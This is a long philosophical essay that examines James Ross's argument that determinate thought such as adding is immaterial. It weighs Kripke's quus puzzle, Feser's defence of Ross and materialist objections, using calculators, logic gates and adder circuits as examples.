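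Ross reasons in the opposite direction about humans. Kripke asks what could make a human organism, considered as a concrete object, compute plus and not quus. Ross replies that if a human being were only a concrete physical object, nothing could. But he holds that human beings do add, arguing that nobody can coherently deny it, and concludes that they are not only physical objects. He and the skeptic therefore agree that physical facts do not settle which function a person is computing, but disagree about whether anything else does.

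Kripke's puzzle also threatens the argument for immateriality, because his skeptic rejects mental facts as well as physical ones. The skeptic argues that sensations, mental images and silent words all fail to determine whether a person means plus. Feser answers that the scholastic tradition counts sensations and mental images as bodily, so Ross should expect them to fail. This answer is consistent, but it leaves open what an act of the intellect has that a mental image lacks.

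Ross extends his claim to nature as a whole. A falling stone roughly follows the law that distance equals half of *g* times the square of the time, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The fit is rough partly because the law is an idealization that assumes a perfect vacuum. Ross argues that some incompossible function, just as idealized, fits the stone's fall equally well.

Ross accepts that some things in nature, such as benzene rings and carbon crystals, have a definite structure. But a description of these structures has to include the kind of matter in them, while a pure function leaves matter out. He compares this to music. The score of Mahler's Second Symphony determines which sounds follow one another, but the sounds of a performance determine a unique score only by convention.

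### Functionalism

Many materialists would say that Ross is looking for adding in the wrong place. Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does, whatever material does it. A mechanical calculator carries a one by turning a gear, and an electronic calculator does so by sending a pulse. Carrying cannot be identical with turning a gear, because the electronic calculator carries without one, so functionalists identify it with the role that the gear and the pulse both play. Adding might likewise be a function that links one brain state to the next, which a computer could also perform.

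Ross agrees that addition cannot be identical with one kind of physical process. But if it is a function linking physical states, those states have to determine that function, as two points determine a straight line, and exclude its rivals. He argues that physical states, including any series of brain states, cannot do this because incompossible functions link the same states equally well. Defining addition as a function therefore creates the problem, even though it lets functionalists avoid tying addition to particular mechanisms such as gears or pulses.

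Kripke's lecture attacked functionalism in a similar way, and Burgess considers this one of the most telling criticisms of it. A brain has limited storage, so the realistic comparison is with a finite automaton, a simple abstract computer whose storage is also limited. Such an automaton can add, but it cannot multiply correctly in every case. A functionalist might instead compare the brain with a Turing machine, which has unlimited storage, but a Turing machine is an abstract program, and every physical realization of it is imperfect. If the functionalist then appeals to what the brain would do without malfunctions, they must again say which program to judge it by.

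However, Burgess does not see how this criticism applies to functionalists like David Lewis, who identified mental states by their typical causes and effects instead of by a program. The same doubt applies to Ross's version. Pain typically results from injury and leads to efforts to end it. Unlike adding, this role does not include a right answer for infinitely many cases, so it leaves little room for a rival like quus. If Ross's argument succeeds, then, it is much stronger against a functionalist account of adding than against one of pain. Thomists could accept this, since they regard pain as bodily.

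*Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* applies Kripke's criticism to physical computers and finds that it casts doubt on their standard definition as physical machines that perform physical computations. Ross would probably accept this result, since he holds that a calculator only simulates calculation.

### From adding to all thinking

Ross needs all thinking to be determinate, not only formal thinking, to rule out a machine that hopes, suspects or asserts something. He argues that whatever one person thinks, indefinitely many others could have thought too, even if they never do. He concludes that every thought has a general form, even if nobody can state it as precisely as the form of squaring. He adds that asserting cannot be halfway between opposed forms, because then it would not be asserting. He admits that this extension is harder to make convincing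 than the main argument.

The extension is indeed weaker. Two people can share the belief that Socrates was bald, although the word "bald" has no exact boundary. So the fact that people share a thought does not show that it excludes every incompatible form. Ross could plausibly insist that both people are definitely *believing* something and not, for example, asking a question, but that is much less precise than addition. Without a better argument for the extension, his case against machines covers logic and mathematics but does not rule out their having much of everyday thought.

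### Numbers and signals

In the last footnote of his article, Ross turns from the form of thinking to its content, or what it is about. The judgment "someone is knocking on my door" could be true in infinitely many situations, since the visitor could be tall or short and the knock loud or soft. Any actual knock has endless details that the judgment leaves out. Ross argues that every product of a physical process has such endless detail and that no content of the understanding does, so no physical product can be such a content.

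In the argument from detail, the physical seems too definite to be a thought, whereas in the main argument it was not definite enough. These claims are compatible, because a calculator can have an exact weight and temperature without having an exact function. But the argument from detail proves less than the main one. A printed sentence about a knock also has endless physical details, such as the exact edges of its letters, that are not part of its meaning. A materialist can say that a thought is likewise a richly detailed brain state with much less detailed content. Inferring from the content that the thought itself is not physical would then commit Pasnau's content fallacy.

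In the same footnote, Ross argues that machines do not add, because addition applies only to numbers and machines process signals that represent numbers. He says the same of statements, musical themes, novels, plays and arguments. He also suggests that the quus argument has a parallel for content, since a thought is definitely about one thing in a way that no physical process is.

The eight-bit circuit illustrates this as well. Engineers often use the digit patterns for 128 to 255 to represent −128 to −1 instead. Under that convention, 11001000 means −56 instead of 200, and the output of 44 is the correct sum of −56 and 100. Even if physics settled exactly how the circuit turns one pattern of digits into another, it would still be uncertain what the signals stand for. So a materialist who rejected the quus argument would still have to explain what makes a signal stand for one number rather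 than another. But people also calculate with signs, such as written digits and spoken words, so Ross has to explain how their signs come to stand for numbers when a machine's do not.

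## Whether human thought is determinate

A materialist who agrees with Ross that no machine adds can say the same about people. On this view, a person working out 68 + 57 only simulates addition, and pure addition is an ideal that no thinker achieves, just as no drawn triangle is perfect. The materialist thus accepts Ross's premise that no physical process is determinate but rejects his premise that some thinking is. Without that second premise, Ross's argument gives no reason to call any thinking immaterial.

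Feser finds essentially this position in the British philosopher Bernard Williams and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who both accepted that nothing fixes a unique content for our thoughts. Dennett, who regarded human meaning as itself derived, counted Quine, Donald Davidson, Ruth Millikan and Richard Rorty as allies. Denying that thought is determinate implies only that nothing about a person singles out addition from the rival functions, such as quus, that fit the person equally well. It does not imply that people get their sums wrong, or that 68 and 57 might not make 125.

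### The price of the denial

Ross called the cost of this denial "astronomical", and Feser expands his remarks into four replies:

1. It is wildly implausible that nobody has ever really added, squared a number or reasoned by modus ponens.
2. Mathematics and logic are bodies of knowledge that depend on such thinking, and natural science depends on them. Quine and Dennett deny determinacy in the name of science, so they undercut what they appeal to.
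3. If nobody ever reasons in a valid form, no argument is valid, including the arguments for the denial.
4. To deny that we add, we must determinately grasp what adding is, so the denial requires the kind of thought that it rules out.

How implausible the denial is depends on what counts as adding. Parents who say their child can add mean that the child usually gets sums right, can do new ones and accepts correction. They have no opinion on whether anything in the child excludes a rule that gives different answers from addition after 10⁴⁰ years. A materialist can agree that children add in the ordinary sense and deny only that anyone adds in Ross's sense.

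The replies about mathematics and validity are harder to answer. Dillard (2014), in *Ross revisited*, made three objections to Feser's defense of Ross, two of which concern thought rather than physical processes. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, quotes and answers them. Dillard argues that the validity of a sentence in a formal language has no more to do with human thinking than photosynthesis in the ferns of the Smoky Mountains has to do with Tasmanian devils. Logical validity would therefore be unaffected even if all human thought were indeterminate. Feser replies that the issue is whether human thought could make contact with logical facts. Modus ponens might still be valid, but there would be no fact about whether anyone had ever reasoned by it rather than by some invalid pattern.

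Suppose an invented rule, "modus quonens", matches modus ponens when the premises are less than a million words long, but otherwise licenses the opposite conclusion. Suppose also that someone infers that the street is wet from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining", and that nothing about the person settles which of the two rules they are following. The conclusion still follows, because the premises cannot be true while it is false. So the claim that no argument would be valid if human thought were indeterminate is too strong, but there would be no fact about whether the reasoner was using a valid form.

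Ross would consider that loss serious, and Feser adds that if nobody reasoned in valid forms, nobody could be rationally justified in believing anything. A materialist can answer that people may rely on a habit of inference that gives the right result in every case they will ever meet, just as they rely on their eyesight without a guarantee that it works in all possible conditions. Accepting this answer means giving up the view that a mathematician's reasoning leaves no room for exceptions, but it does not mean that mathematics is an illusion.

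### Can anyone deny adding without grasping it?

Feser's last reply is the most ambitious, because it aims to show that it is self-defeating to deny that human thought is determinate. Ross argues that denying that one is adding involves a determinate thought, though that thought is not itself adding. Anyone who says that people only approximate addition must be able to say what they approximate, and defining addition already requires thinking in a form that excludes rival functions. Someone who wonders whether they have only ever simulated adding must think of adding in particular, even to be mistaken about it. Ross adds that nobody can define simulation without first having the idea of the function being simulated.

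Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, argues similarly against a more extreme materialist, who says that there are no logical or mathematical rules at all. If there are no rules of inference, there is no standard by which the materialist's conclusion that such rules do not exist follows from anything.

Ross's version has these steps:

1. To deny that anyone adds, a person has to think of addition.
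2. A thought is of addition only if it excludes quaddition and every other rival.
3. So whoever denies that anyone adds has at least one determinate thought.

The materialist should dispute step 2. People can think about baldness, and correctly deny that someone is bald, although "bald" has no exact boundary. Likewise, our use of "addition" might leave open, in remote cases, which function the word stands for. On the materialist's view, the sentence "nothing about us singles out addition" is true whether "addition" means addition or quaddition, because nothing about us rules out the other function. So the materialist can say something true without first having a thought that meets Ross's standard.

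Paul Churchland ridiculed a similar charge of self-defeat. He imagined a believer in vital spirits who tells a critic that the critic must have a vital spirit, since otherwise the critic would be dead and unable to object. The believer assumes the theory of life that the critic rejects, and Step 2 makes the same kind of assumption about thought.

Feser, following the American philosopher John Searle, replies that the puzzles about meaning presuppose determinate understanding. Quine could not describe the choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" without understanding the difference, at least in his own case. Kripke wrote that "plus", in its usual meaning, denotes a completely precise function. But a skeptic may take ordinary meanings for granted at the start of an argument in order to show that they lead to trouble. The skeptic's difficulty comes at the end, when he has to say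 what his own words mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "incredible and self-defeating", and he offered the appeal to a community's shared use of words as a way to avoid it.

### What it takes to define a function

A teacher might define addition for whole numbers in two lines:

- x + 0 = x
- x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

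Ross holds that understanding these lines is a determinate act of thought. On the community view, the teacher has defined addition if other people accept the lines as a definition and the teacher then uses them as others do.

Writing the lines is not enough to define a function, since a child could copy them without understanding. But the understanding that the child lacks may consist of abilities, such as working out sums from the lines, explaining each step, and noticing that Kripke's function breaks the second line (2 quus 56 is 58, but 2 quus 57 is 5). People show these abilities in what they do and say, and by Ross's own argument, whatever a person does and says fits more than one function. Ross therefore needs something in the teacher beyond everything the teacher could ever do or say. The self-defeat argument assumes, but does not prove, that defining a function requires this further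 element.

Dillard defends a modest version of the community view. According to Feser, Dillard suggested in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) that a critic could reject Ross's first premise and adopt Kripke's solution or a similar one from Quine. In his second paper, Dillard says that people mean and understand things in a minimal sense as long as their words do not provoke "bizarreness reactions" in others, such as blank stares.

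Feser has good counterexamples to this as a test of logical reasoning. One argument is that the sky must be blue because either it is blue or two and two make five, and two and two do not make five. This is valid, but beginning students find it bizarre. Many people would nod at the argument that it must be raining because rain always wets the streets and the streets are wet, although this is invalid. Feser adds that a skeptic can ask what a nod or a grimace means, just as he can ask what "plus" means.

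The counterexamples count against Dillard's test, but less against Kripke's solution. Kripke describes only when people may properly claim that Jones means addition, and he treats their agreement as a brute fact. He does not say that agreement makes an argument valid or makes 125 the right sum. He also does not claim that people's reactions determine what someone means, so the question of what a grimace means does not refute him. Feser has a more basic objection. He thinks it is incoherent to claim that there is no fact about what anyone means, so no account of our practices can make that claim acceptable.

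The British philosopher Simon Blackburn points out that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they fit rival functions as well as an individual's do. On the community view, then, nothing would settle whether humanity means addition or a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for anyone ever to use. This is hard to believe, because people who learn to add seem to themselves to understand a rule for every number, and when someone describes quus to them, they immediately reject it as not what they meant. That conviction is better evidence for Ross's first premise than the self-defeat argument is. As Feser says in his first reply, a person may reasonably trust it more than any argument that nobody adds.

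### The skeptic and the mind

Even if some thinking is determinate, Ross has to explain why Kripke's skeptic is right about machines but wrong about minds. Feser concedes that the skeptic is right about images and sensations, which scholastics count as bodily, but not about concepts. He finds support in the philosopher Warren Goldfarb, who argued in 1985 that the case against images and sensations does not apply to the theory of Gottlob Frege, the German founder of modern logic. Frege held that the sense of a word is something objective that many people can grasp, not a physical thing or a private mental item like an image.

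But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Frege's senses among ten candidates that Kripke's skeptic examines and rejects. Even if the sense of "plus" determines the answer to every sum, the skeptic can ask what makes it true that a person has grasped that sense and not the sense of "quus". Ross does not put senses in a realm of their own, but the same question arises about the act by which an intellect grasps addition.

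In a footnote, Ross complains that Kripke gets the order of explanation backward by inferring from doubts about what I *meant* that what I *do* is indeterminate. Ross is more certain that he adds than he is of any theory of meaning. This is a reasonable place to start, but it does not answer the skeptic, who can ask what makes the activity adding.

The remaining option is to say that meaning addition is a basic kind of mental state, which does not consist in anything else. Kripke admitted that this might be irrefutable, but called it "desperate" and said that it left the nature of the state "completely mysterious". One reason is that it would be a finite state of a finite mind, yet would settle infinitely many cases that the person has never thought of or stored. Another is that people would have to know without inference what the state requires of them.

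Feser replies that the state seems mysterious only to someone who expects meaning to be explained by something else, such as behavior or images. He agrees with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel that Kripke's puzzle is best read as showing that this expectation is absurd. He also thinks mystery is much better than incoherence.

Feser points out that scholastic philosophers accepted something like this basic state centuries before Kripke. Following the seventeenth-century Thomist John of St. Thomas, Francis Parker and Henry Veatch distinguish material signs from formal signs. Smoke, a barber's pole and a written word are material signs, because each has a nature apart from what it signifies. One can describe the color of the pole, for example, without mentioning barbers. A concept is a formal sign, whose whole nature is to be about what it is about, so the skeptic cannot separate it from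 its meaning and interpret it differently.

Parker and Veatch also argue that there must be formal signs. People find out what a material sign means by turning to other signs, as when they look up a word in a dictionary. If all signs were like this, the search would never end. The search does have to end, but it might end in something other than a sign. Blackburn thinks it ends in people's trained use of words. Adults teach a child "red" by pointing at red things and correcting mistakes, and the child need not consult any inner sign. A Thomist can object that training and use are finite, and so fit many rules. But that objection rests on finitude, and the regress adds nothing to it.

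Ramos-Díaz uses another regress argument. If only a designer's intentions settle which rule a machine follows, and those intentions are purely physical, then they too need someone to interpret them. He argues that the regress must end in a mind that needs no interpreter. Since he holds that anything purely physical would need one, he infers that this mind is not purely physical. He rejects Dennett's alternative, that no meaning is original, arguing that if it were true, nobody could even grasp the argument for it. The regress argument is therefore no stronger than the self-defeat argument it depends on.

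### Other people's thoughts and yesterday's

Dillard's remaining objection is that if thinking is immaterial and people observe only one another's bodies, nobody could know what anyone else means. Feser answers that this is the problem of other minds, which materialists face too. Dillard himself suggests that meanings might be physical even though nobody could infer them from physical facts, which leaves just as wide a gap between what people observe and what others mean.

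Feser is right that the problem is general, but Ross's theory makes one version of it worse. Ross says that calculators get sums right without adding. If so, correct answers alone can never show that anyone or anything adds. Someone who hears a neighbor give correct sums needs another reason to think that the neighbor adds. The obvious reason is that the neighbor is human, and so presumably thinks as other humans do. A Thomist can readily give this reason, because Thomists hold that living things of one kind share the same natural powers.

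Dillard extends the objection to a person's own past. He seems to allow that a basic act of thinking could settle what someone means now. But he argues that a person's behavior with the "+" sign yesterday does not settle whether they were adding, quadding or thinking of nothing at all, so they cannot know which it was. Feser replies that people remember their past thoughts as well as their past behavior. Memory can fail, but that is a problem for any view of thought.

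This reply works only if the memory of a thought is as determinate as the thought was. A remembered image or phrase would not be enough, because Feser counts images as bodily and indeterminate. The intellect must therefore have a memory of its own. Aquinas held that the intellect retains what it has understood, so Feser can say this without departing from his tradition. But he would then have to claim that whatever the intellect stores between acts of thinking is determinate, as well as the acts themselves.

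### What "immaterial" explains

Ross argues that a machine's operations are finite and that many functions fit them equally well. Human acts of thinking are also finite in number, and each occurs at a particular time. This raises the question of why one such act can settle infinitely many cases if no physical process can.

Immateriality alone cannot explain how thought is determinate. If a spirit did arithmetic by running through sentences in an immaterial inner language, the skeptic could ask whether its word for "plus" meant addition or quaddition. Anyone who accepts Kripke's argument about silent speech in human beings could ask the same. An immaterial thing needs some further feature to think determinately, and calling it immaterial does not identify that feature.

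On the Thomists' positive account, the intellect takes in the form of what it knows, so that the form itself, and not merely a sign of it, is present in thought. If the form of addition is present, it settles every sum. But Thomists still have to explain how the intellect acquired that form and not the form of quaddition. According to Aquinas, the intellect abstracts its concepts from phantasms, which Feser considers indeterminate. A pupil who learns addition from examples has seen only finitely many, and all of them also fit a version of quaddition that differs from addition only for larger numbers. The intellect must somehow get from these indeterminate materials to the form of addition. Ross concedes in a footnote that how abstraction could happen at all is "totally beyond the resources of any known experimental or formal science."

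In the same footnote, Ross argues that the intellect's range is unlimited. A brain has only finitely many states, perhaps 10¹⁴⁰, so if each thought were a brain state, there would be infinitely many theorems that nobody could understand. Ross thinks that, accidents aside, people can understand any theorem. But most theorems are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Ross can call this limit an accident only by assuming that it lies outside the intellect, which a materialist would deny.

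Ramos-Díaz addresses the question of infinite cases more directly. He says that following a rule does not require working through all its cases, only a power to distinguish the rule from its rivals. He holds that humans have this power and purely physical systems lack it, but he does not explain why.

An argument can succeed without such an explanation. A detective who doesn't know how a thief got in may still prove that it wasn't through the door. Likewise, if some thinking is determinate and nothing physical can be, then some thinking is not wholly physical, even if nobody understands how it works. But then Ross cannot fault materialists for lacking an explanation of determinacy too. If a thought can settle infinitely many cases simply because that is its nature, a materialist can ask why an ability of a living brain could not do the same. To rule that out, Ross needs his second premise,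 that no physical process is determinate.

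## Whether physical processes are indeterminate

Ross uses the premise that no physical process is determinate to argue both that human thinking is not wholly physical and that machines never add. A single physical process with one definite pure function would refute the premise as it stands, though Ross could still defend a narrower version.

Several of the main objections come from Dillard's first paper, *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*. There Dillard also rejects Peter Geach's argument that thinking, unlike basic physical processes, has no precise position in time.

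### Missing evidence or missing facts

According to Feser, Dillard argues that Ross shows at most that physical evidence cannot establish which function someone is computing. This would not mean that nothing determines which function it is. In a burglary, for example, the evidence may fit two suspects equally well even though only one of them did it.

Ross rejects this reading, writing that a machine's function is indeterminate "physically and logically, not just epistemically". Kripke's skeptic also allows unlimited knowledge of the facts. Feser compares Ross to a geometry teacher who tells a class that there are no perfect circles in the material world, meaning that none could turn up, not just that none has been found.

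But not all of Ross's reasons support the premise that nothing physical settles which function a machine computes. He points out that any finite run of outputs fits many functions and that many curves pass through the same points, but these are facts about data. Many curves also pass through five photographed positions of a ball in flight, yet the ball took only one path. To show that nothing physical settles a machine's function, Ross has to consider everything physical about the machine, including its structure and what it would have done with other inputs. Dillard's objection shows that finite outputs alone cannot support the premise, though it does not refute it.

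In his second paper, Dillard compares thinking to mitosis, in which a cell divides so that each new nucleus gets a copy of the parent's chromosomes. He invents a process, "schmitosis," that does the same for a vast number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions, but nobody concludes that mitosis is unreal or immaterial. Dillard suggests that mitosis is a physical process that lower-level physical facts do not determine, and that thinking may be another.

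Feser is willing to grant the claim about cells, because Aristotelians hold that trees and water have powers that their parts do not account for. He replies that Ross argues from the determinate content of thought, and that mitosis has no content. But Ross's premise covers every physical process, with or without content, and Ross applied it to falling stones.

Ross's remarks about benzene rings suggest a better reply. A description of mitosis has to mention chromosomes, so mitosis is a definite natural structure and not a pure function. This answers the example, but it narrows the premise to the claim that no physical process determinately has a *pure function*. Feser's concession also helps materialists, because if a physical process can have features that the facts about its parts do not settle, adding might be one of them. The fact that mitosis has no content does not rule this out.

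### One gate, two functions

Dillard also takes the difference between two electronic circuits, the and-gate and the or-gate, to be a determinate physical fact. An and-gate gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, while an or-gate gives 1 when at least one is. Feser answers with Kripke's point that the physics of a circuit does not determine whether it is malfunctioning.

A simpler problem affects even a gate that works perfectly. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe a gate whose voltages are either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high. The last two columns below translate each row into 1s and 0s, first with high as 1 and then with low as 1.

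| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if high voltage counts as 1, and OR if low voltage does. Nothing about the gate determines which voltage counts as 1, so Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes.

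Dillard's example therefore fails, but it does not fully support Ross either, because the voltages are fixed. Fresco and colleagues call a list of a system's physical inputs and outputs its "grounding function". They stress that a proposed grounding function is a scientific hypothesis and can be wrong. Suppose an engineer who treats high as 1 builds both an and-gate and an or-gate. Given one low and one high input, the and-gate's output is low and the or-gate's is high, so the two can be told apart with a voltmeter. The gates therefore have a determinate physical difference, though that difference alone is not the difference between AND and OR.

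The two descriptions of the gate also agree about everything it does. If the output is high only when both inputs are high, then it is low whenever at least one input is low. Addition and quaddition, by contrast, give different outputs for some of the same inputs. The example of the gate therefore shows that a gate's logical function depends on how people label the voltages, not that the physical process is indeterminate.

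Some circuits compute the same function whichever voltage is labeled 1. An inverter turns high voltage into low and low into high, so it computes NOT under either labeling. Fresco and colleagues point out that the same is true of any circuit built only from parts whose functions stay the same when the labels are swapped. A Thomist can still ask why either voltage should stand for truth at all, which is a question about meaning. Ross can also propose a rival function that matches NOT until the inverter burns out. Whether such rivals are as good as NOT depends on how far a device's structure determines which function it computes.

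### What a machine would do

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call a feature like this a disposition, and machines have dispositions too. Even if nobody has ever entered 68 + 57 into a calculator, its wiring and the laws of nature determine that it would show 125. That rules out the original quus function, which gives 5.

Kripke replied that a person's dispositions are finite. Jackman's *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* quotes Kripke's remark that some numbers are too large for a mind or brain to grasp, so a person might die of old age before hearing the whole question. The skeptic can redefine quaddition to match addition for all numbers within a person's reach and give 5 beyond them. The same goes for machines, which have limited memory and eventually break down.

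Ramos-Díaz illustrates the point with a conductor that takes in a number of voltage pulses and puts out the same number. It seems to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given. But suppose that the conductor stops working above ten pulses. It then fits another rule equally well, "quidentity", which returns the number given up to the device's limit and 0 beyond it. People on a planet whose mathematics used quidentity could examine the same conductor and call it flawless. Ramos-Díaz argues that nothing can follow two incompatible rules at once in the same respect, and that the physical facts give no reason to prefer either rule. He infers that the conductor's physical properties alone don't make it follow either one.

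However, this reasoning depends on cases that the device cannot reach, and some functions have no such cases. The eight-bit circuit that gives 44 for 200 and 100 accepts only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so a tester could try them all, leaving none on which a rival function could differ. Ross can still propose a rival whose answers change after 10⁴⁰ years, but its results also depend on the date, so it is a different kind of function.

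Ross's premise is therefore too strong as he states it. A working circuit can have one definite table of inputs and outputs, at least as a table of voltages. This does not show that the circuit adds, because addition also covers numbers too large for the circuit to represent. Ross can instead make the narrower claim that no physical process determinately has a function with unlimited cases. This weakens his argument only slightly, since addition, squaring and modus ponens all have unlimited cases.

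### Conditions of normal operation

To argue that a machine has an unlimited function, a materialist can appeal to what the machine would do under ideal conditions. The conductor example comes from the computer scientist Edward Stabler, who used it to defend this approach. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), Stabler held that a physical system computes a function if physical laws guarantee the right outputs whenever the system operates normally for long enough. He argued that this standard account avoids Kripke's criticisms without circularity.

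Ramos-Díaz, following the philosopher Jeff Buechner, replies that "normally" is ambiguous. It may mean that the device behaves as one would expect from physical laws, in which case a conductor that fails above ten pulses because of its physical makeup is still operating normally. Or it may mean that the device gives the outputs it should, but nobody can say which outputs those are without first saying which rule the device is following, and that is the question at issue. Physics cannot supply this second sense because, as Burgess notes, physicists stopped attributing purposes to things four centuries ago.

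A materialist can try to describe the ideal conditions without mentioning any rule. Many adding circuits consist of a row of identical units, one for each column of digits. Each unit takes two binary digits and a carry from the column to its right, and produces one digit of the answer and a carry for the next column. There are only eight possible combinations of inputs. An engineer who had never heard of addition could follow the instruction "attach more units of the same kind, and replace any that wear out." However many units the engineer attached, the row would correctly add any two numbers that fit into it, provided there was one more column for the final carry. The row could give 5 for all large numbers only if some part of it responded to the size of the numbers, and no part does.

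This is probably the best physical candidate for what Ross says is present in a single act of adding. The machine does not store infinitely many sums. It has a step that works the same way in every column, and the step does not depend on how many columns there are. (Whether trained neural networks contain anything similar is an empirical question.)

Jackman makes a related point about people. Someone who has to add 1 to a numeral ending in 7 will change the 7 to an 8 and ignore the digits before it, even if the numeral is too long to read in a lifetime. A person whose rule changed for very large numbers would have to check the length first. So people have dispositions that favor addition over some of its rivals, even where they could never complete a calculation. Jackman calls this only a start because some rivals remain, such as a function whose result for two enormous numbers differs from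 their sum by a single digit.

Kripke objected to appeals to ideal conditions on the grounds that there may be many ways to enlarge a brain or extend a life, and some might make the person calculate in a nonstandard way. Allowing only those that preserve addition would beg the question. It is also unclear why the behavior of a vastly enlarged successor should determine what the original person is doing now.

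The first part of this answer is weaker against the row of identical units, because the instruction to attach more of them does not mention addition. But the second part still has force. A row of eight units with nowhere to put the last carry gives 44 for the inputs 200 and 100, and no physical fact makes 44 a mistake. The structure shows how to extend the machine so that it gives larger sums, but not that anyone *should* do so.

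The appeal to dispositions weakens Ross's premise considerably. Physical structure can count against strange alternatives to addition, such as quaddition, and materialists can explain how without assuming that the machine adds. But they have not found a standard in that structure that makes some outputs errors. A materialist could do without one and say that a machine's function is whatever it is disposed to do. Its function would then be definite, but no machine could ever get a sum wrong, whereas a person who forgets to carry is adding badly.

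Jackman suggests that such a standard might come from a person's other, more firmly entrenched dispositions, so that an error is a response that conflicts with them. Someone who calls a raccoon in poor light a cat has made a mistake, because the same person would call it a raccoon up close and in good light. Most calculators have nothing comparable, but people check their sums and accept corrections, and a machine could be built to do the same. Ross would reply that these dispositions are also just tendencies, and that a tendency does not become correct by being stronger than another. Jackman's account also assumes that what people mean is a matter of how they use words, which Ross rejects.

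### Lewis on natural functions

David Lewis and his followers proposed a different way to exclude quaddition. They held that some distinctions reflect real divisions in the world, while others are artificial. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. If addition is likewise more natural than quaddition, a machine or person whose behavior fits both may count as adding.

Burgess explains the idea with a crystal. A diamond cutter taps only a small part of the surface, but the crystal splits along a plane that runs all the way through it. The taps determine that plane only together with the structure of the crystal. In the same way, a finite number of calculations might pick out one infinite function with the help of objective divisions among functions.

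Kripke briefly considered the similar proposal that a person means the simplest function that fits their answers. He objected that nobody had worked out how to measure simplicity, and that a human measure would also need interpretation. Lewis's version avoids the second problem because the divisions are supposed to exist whatever people think. Burgess can respond to it only with an "incredulous stare", the reaction Lewis said his metaphysics often got, and wonders whether Kripke has a better answer.

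Thomists cannot easily share Burgess's incredulity, since they too believe that the world has real divisions that people discover rather than invent. They have good reason to say that being green, unlike being grue, is a real quality of an emerald. Ross, however, treats grue-like descriptions as equal to ordinary ones when he argues that every physical process is indeterminate. A Thomist who regards such descriptions as artificial should find that argument less convincing than Ross did.

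Ross could respond that a ranking of functions is not a fact about any machine. Even if addition is the most natural function that fits a calculator's behavior, someone still has to explain why that makes it the function the calculator computes. Lewis's proposal also weakens Ross's premise only for people who accept natural divisions among functions, and only where one candidate is clearly more natural than the rest. AND and OR seem equally natural, and so, arguably, do ordinary addition and addition modulo 256.

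### The brain and its surroundings

Brian Leftow, an American philosopher of religion, tentatively raised another possibility in 2010. He allowed that processes in the brain may not determine the content of a thought, but suggested that the brain and its physical environment together might do so. Feser makes three replies:

1. Quine's linguist already knows about the surroundings. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so the environment does not show which of them "gavagai" means.
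2. Every triangle is a trilateral (a figure with three sides), and every trilateral is a triangle. The two concepts differ, but the same figures fall under both, so causal contact with those figures cannot explain the difference.
3. Kripke's question about malfunction applies to a machine of any size. If the brain and the rest of the universe form one large system, nothing physical settles whether the system is adding correctly or quadding badly.

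Ramos-Díaz agrees that the environment makes no difference, because his argument covers all physical properties, inside and outside the head.

The environment can settle some things that a device alone does not, although the replies are strongest against the claim that it could settle everything. In the eight-bit circuit, the pattern 11001000 can stand for either 200 or −56. Suppose the circuit is connected to a turnstile and starts at zero. If it adds one for each arrival, the pattern appears after 200 people have come in. If it subtracts one for each departure, the pattern appears after 56 people have gone out. The same pattern keeps track of arrivals in one case and departures in the other, and this difference is physical.

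Feser could reasonably reply that the turnstile still does not give a precise meaning to the pattern, which might stand for people, bodies or turns of the gate. But he would then be accepting that the surroundings rule out some candidates. The surroundings cannot help decide between addition and a rival that differs only for numbers larger than any collection of objects in the universe. Leftow's suggestion therefore bears mainly on what signals are about and does not affect Ross's claim about unlimited functions.

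### Causal powers

Dillard's most interesting objection uses the Thomists' own theory of nature. Aristotelians hold that a match is by nature directed toward flame. If so, a wholly material thing seems to have a determinate tendency, which Ross says is impossible.

Feser replies that a thing has its causal powers because of its form, and that forms in matter are always individual and imperfect. A match's power therefore only approximates an ideal. Only the intellect considers a form as a universal. Feser later added that he does not mean that forms exist only in the mind. The form of Socrates is in Socrates himself, but humanness as a universal exists only in the intellect, which abstracts it from Socrates and other people.

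But approximating a form is different from being indeterminate between forms. A hand-drawn circle has a single, definite shape, and that shape is not a perfect circle. Ross drew the same distinction in discussing the falling stone.

Imperfection also matters less in digital electronics than in drawings. In the gate that Fresco and colleagues describe, 1.1 volts and 1.4 volts both count as high. Small variations in voltage within the limits don't change the table of high and low outputs, so an imperfect material can give results that fit the table exactly.

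Feser also replies with an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Fresh meat will satisfy a dog looking for food, but so will canned meat or a vegetable product that looks, smells and tastes the same. Nothing about the dog makes its state a representation of meat in particular, rather than of anything that seems like meat. Feser concludes that a state can be directed toward something without having the determinacy of a concept, just as an ambiguous word can indicate a range of meanings without determining which one is meant.

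This reply is better, because it shows that animal appetites discriminate less finely than concepts do. But they exclude some things, since the dog is not looking for stones. A match, too, is directed toward flame, and not toward flame until the year 3000 and frost afterwards. If its power did not exclude that rival, it would be hard to see why Aristotelians say it is directed toward flame. If it does exclude the rival, then a purely material thing can exclude at least one function of the kind Ross borrowed from Goodman.

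Kripke's argument about malfunction assumes that nothing in nature has a purpose unless some mind gives it one. Thomists reject that assumption on Aristotelian grounds. They hold that a heart is for pumping blood whether or not anyone thinks so, and that a heart that fails to pump is defective by its own nature. A Thomist can still use Kripke's argument against calculators, which are artifacts, but it is harder to use against a brain, which is a natural organ and may have a natural function. Some materialists try to get similar norms from natural selection or from training.

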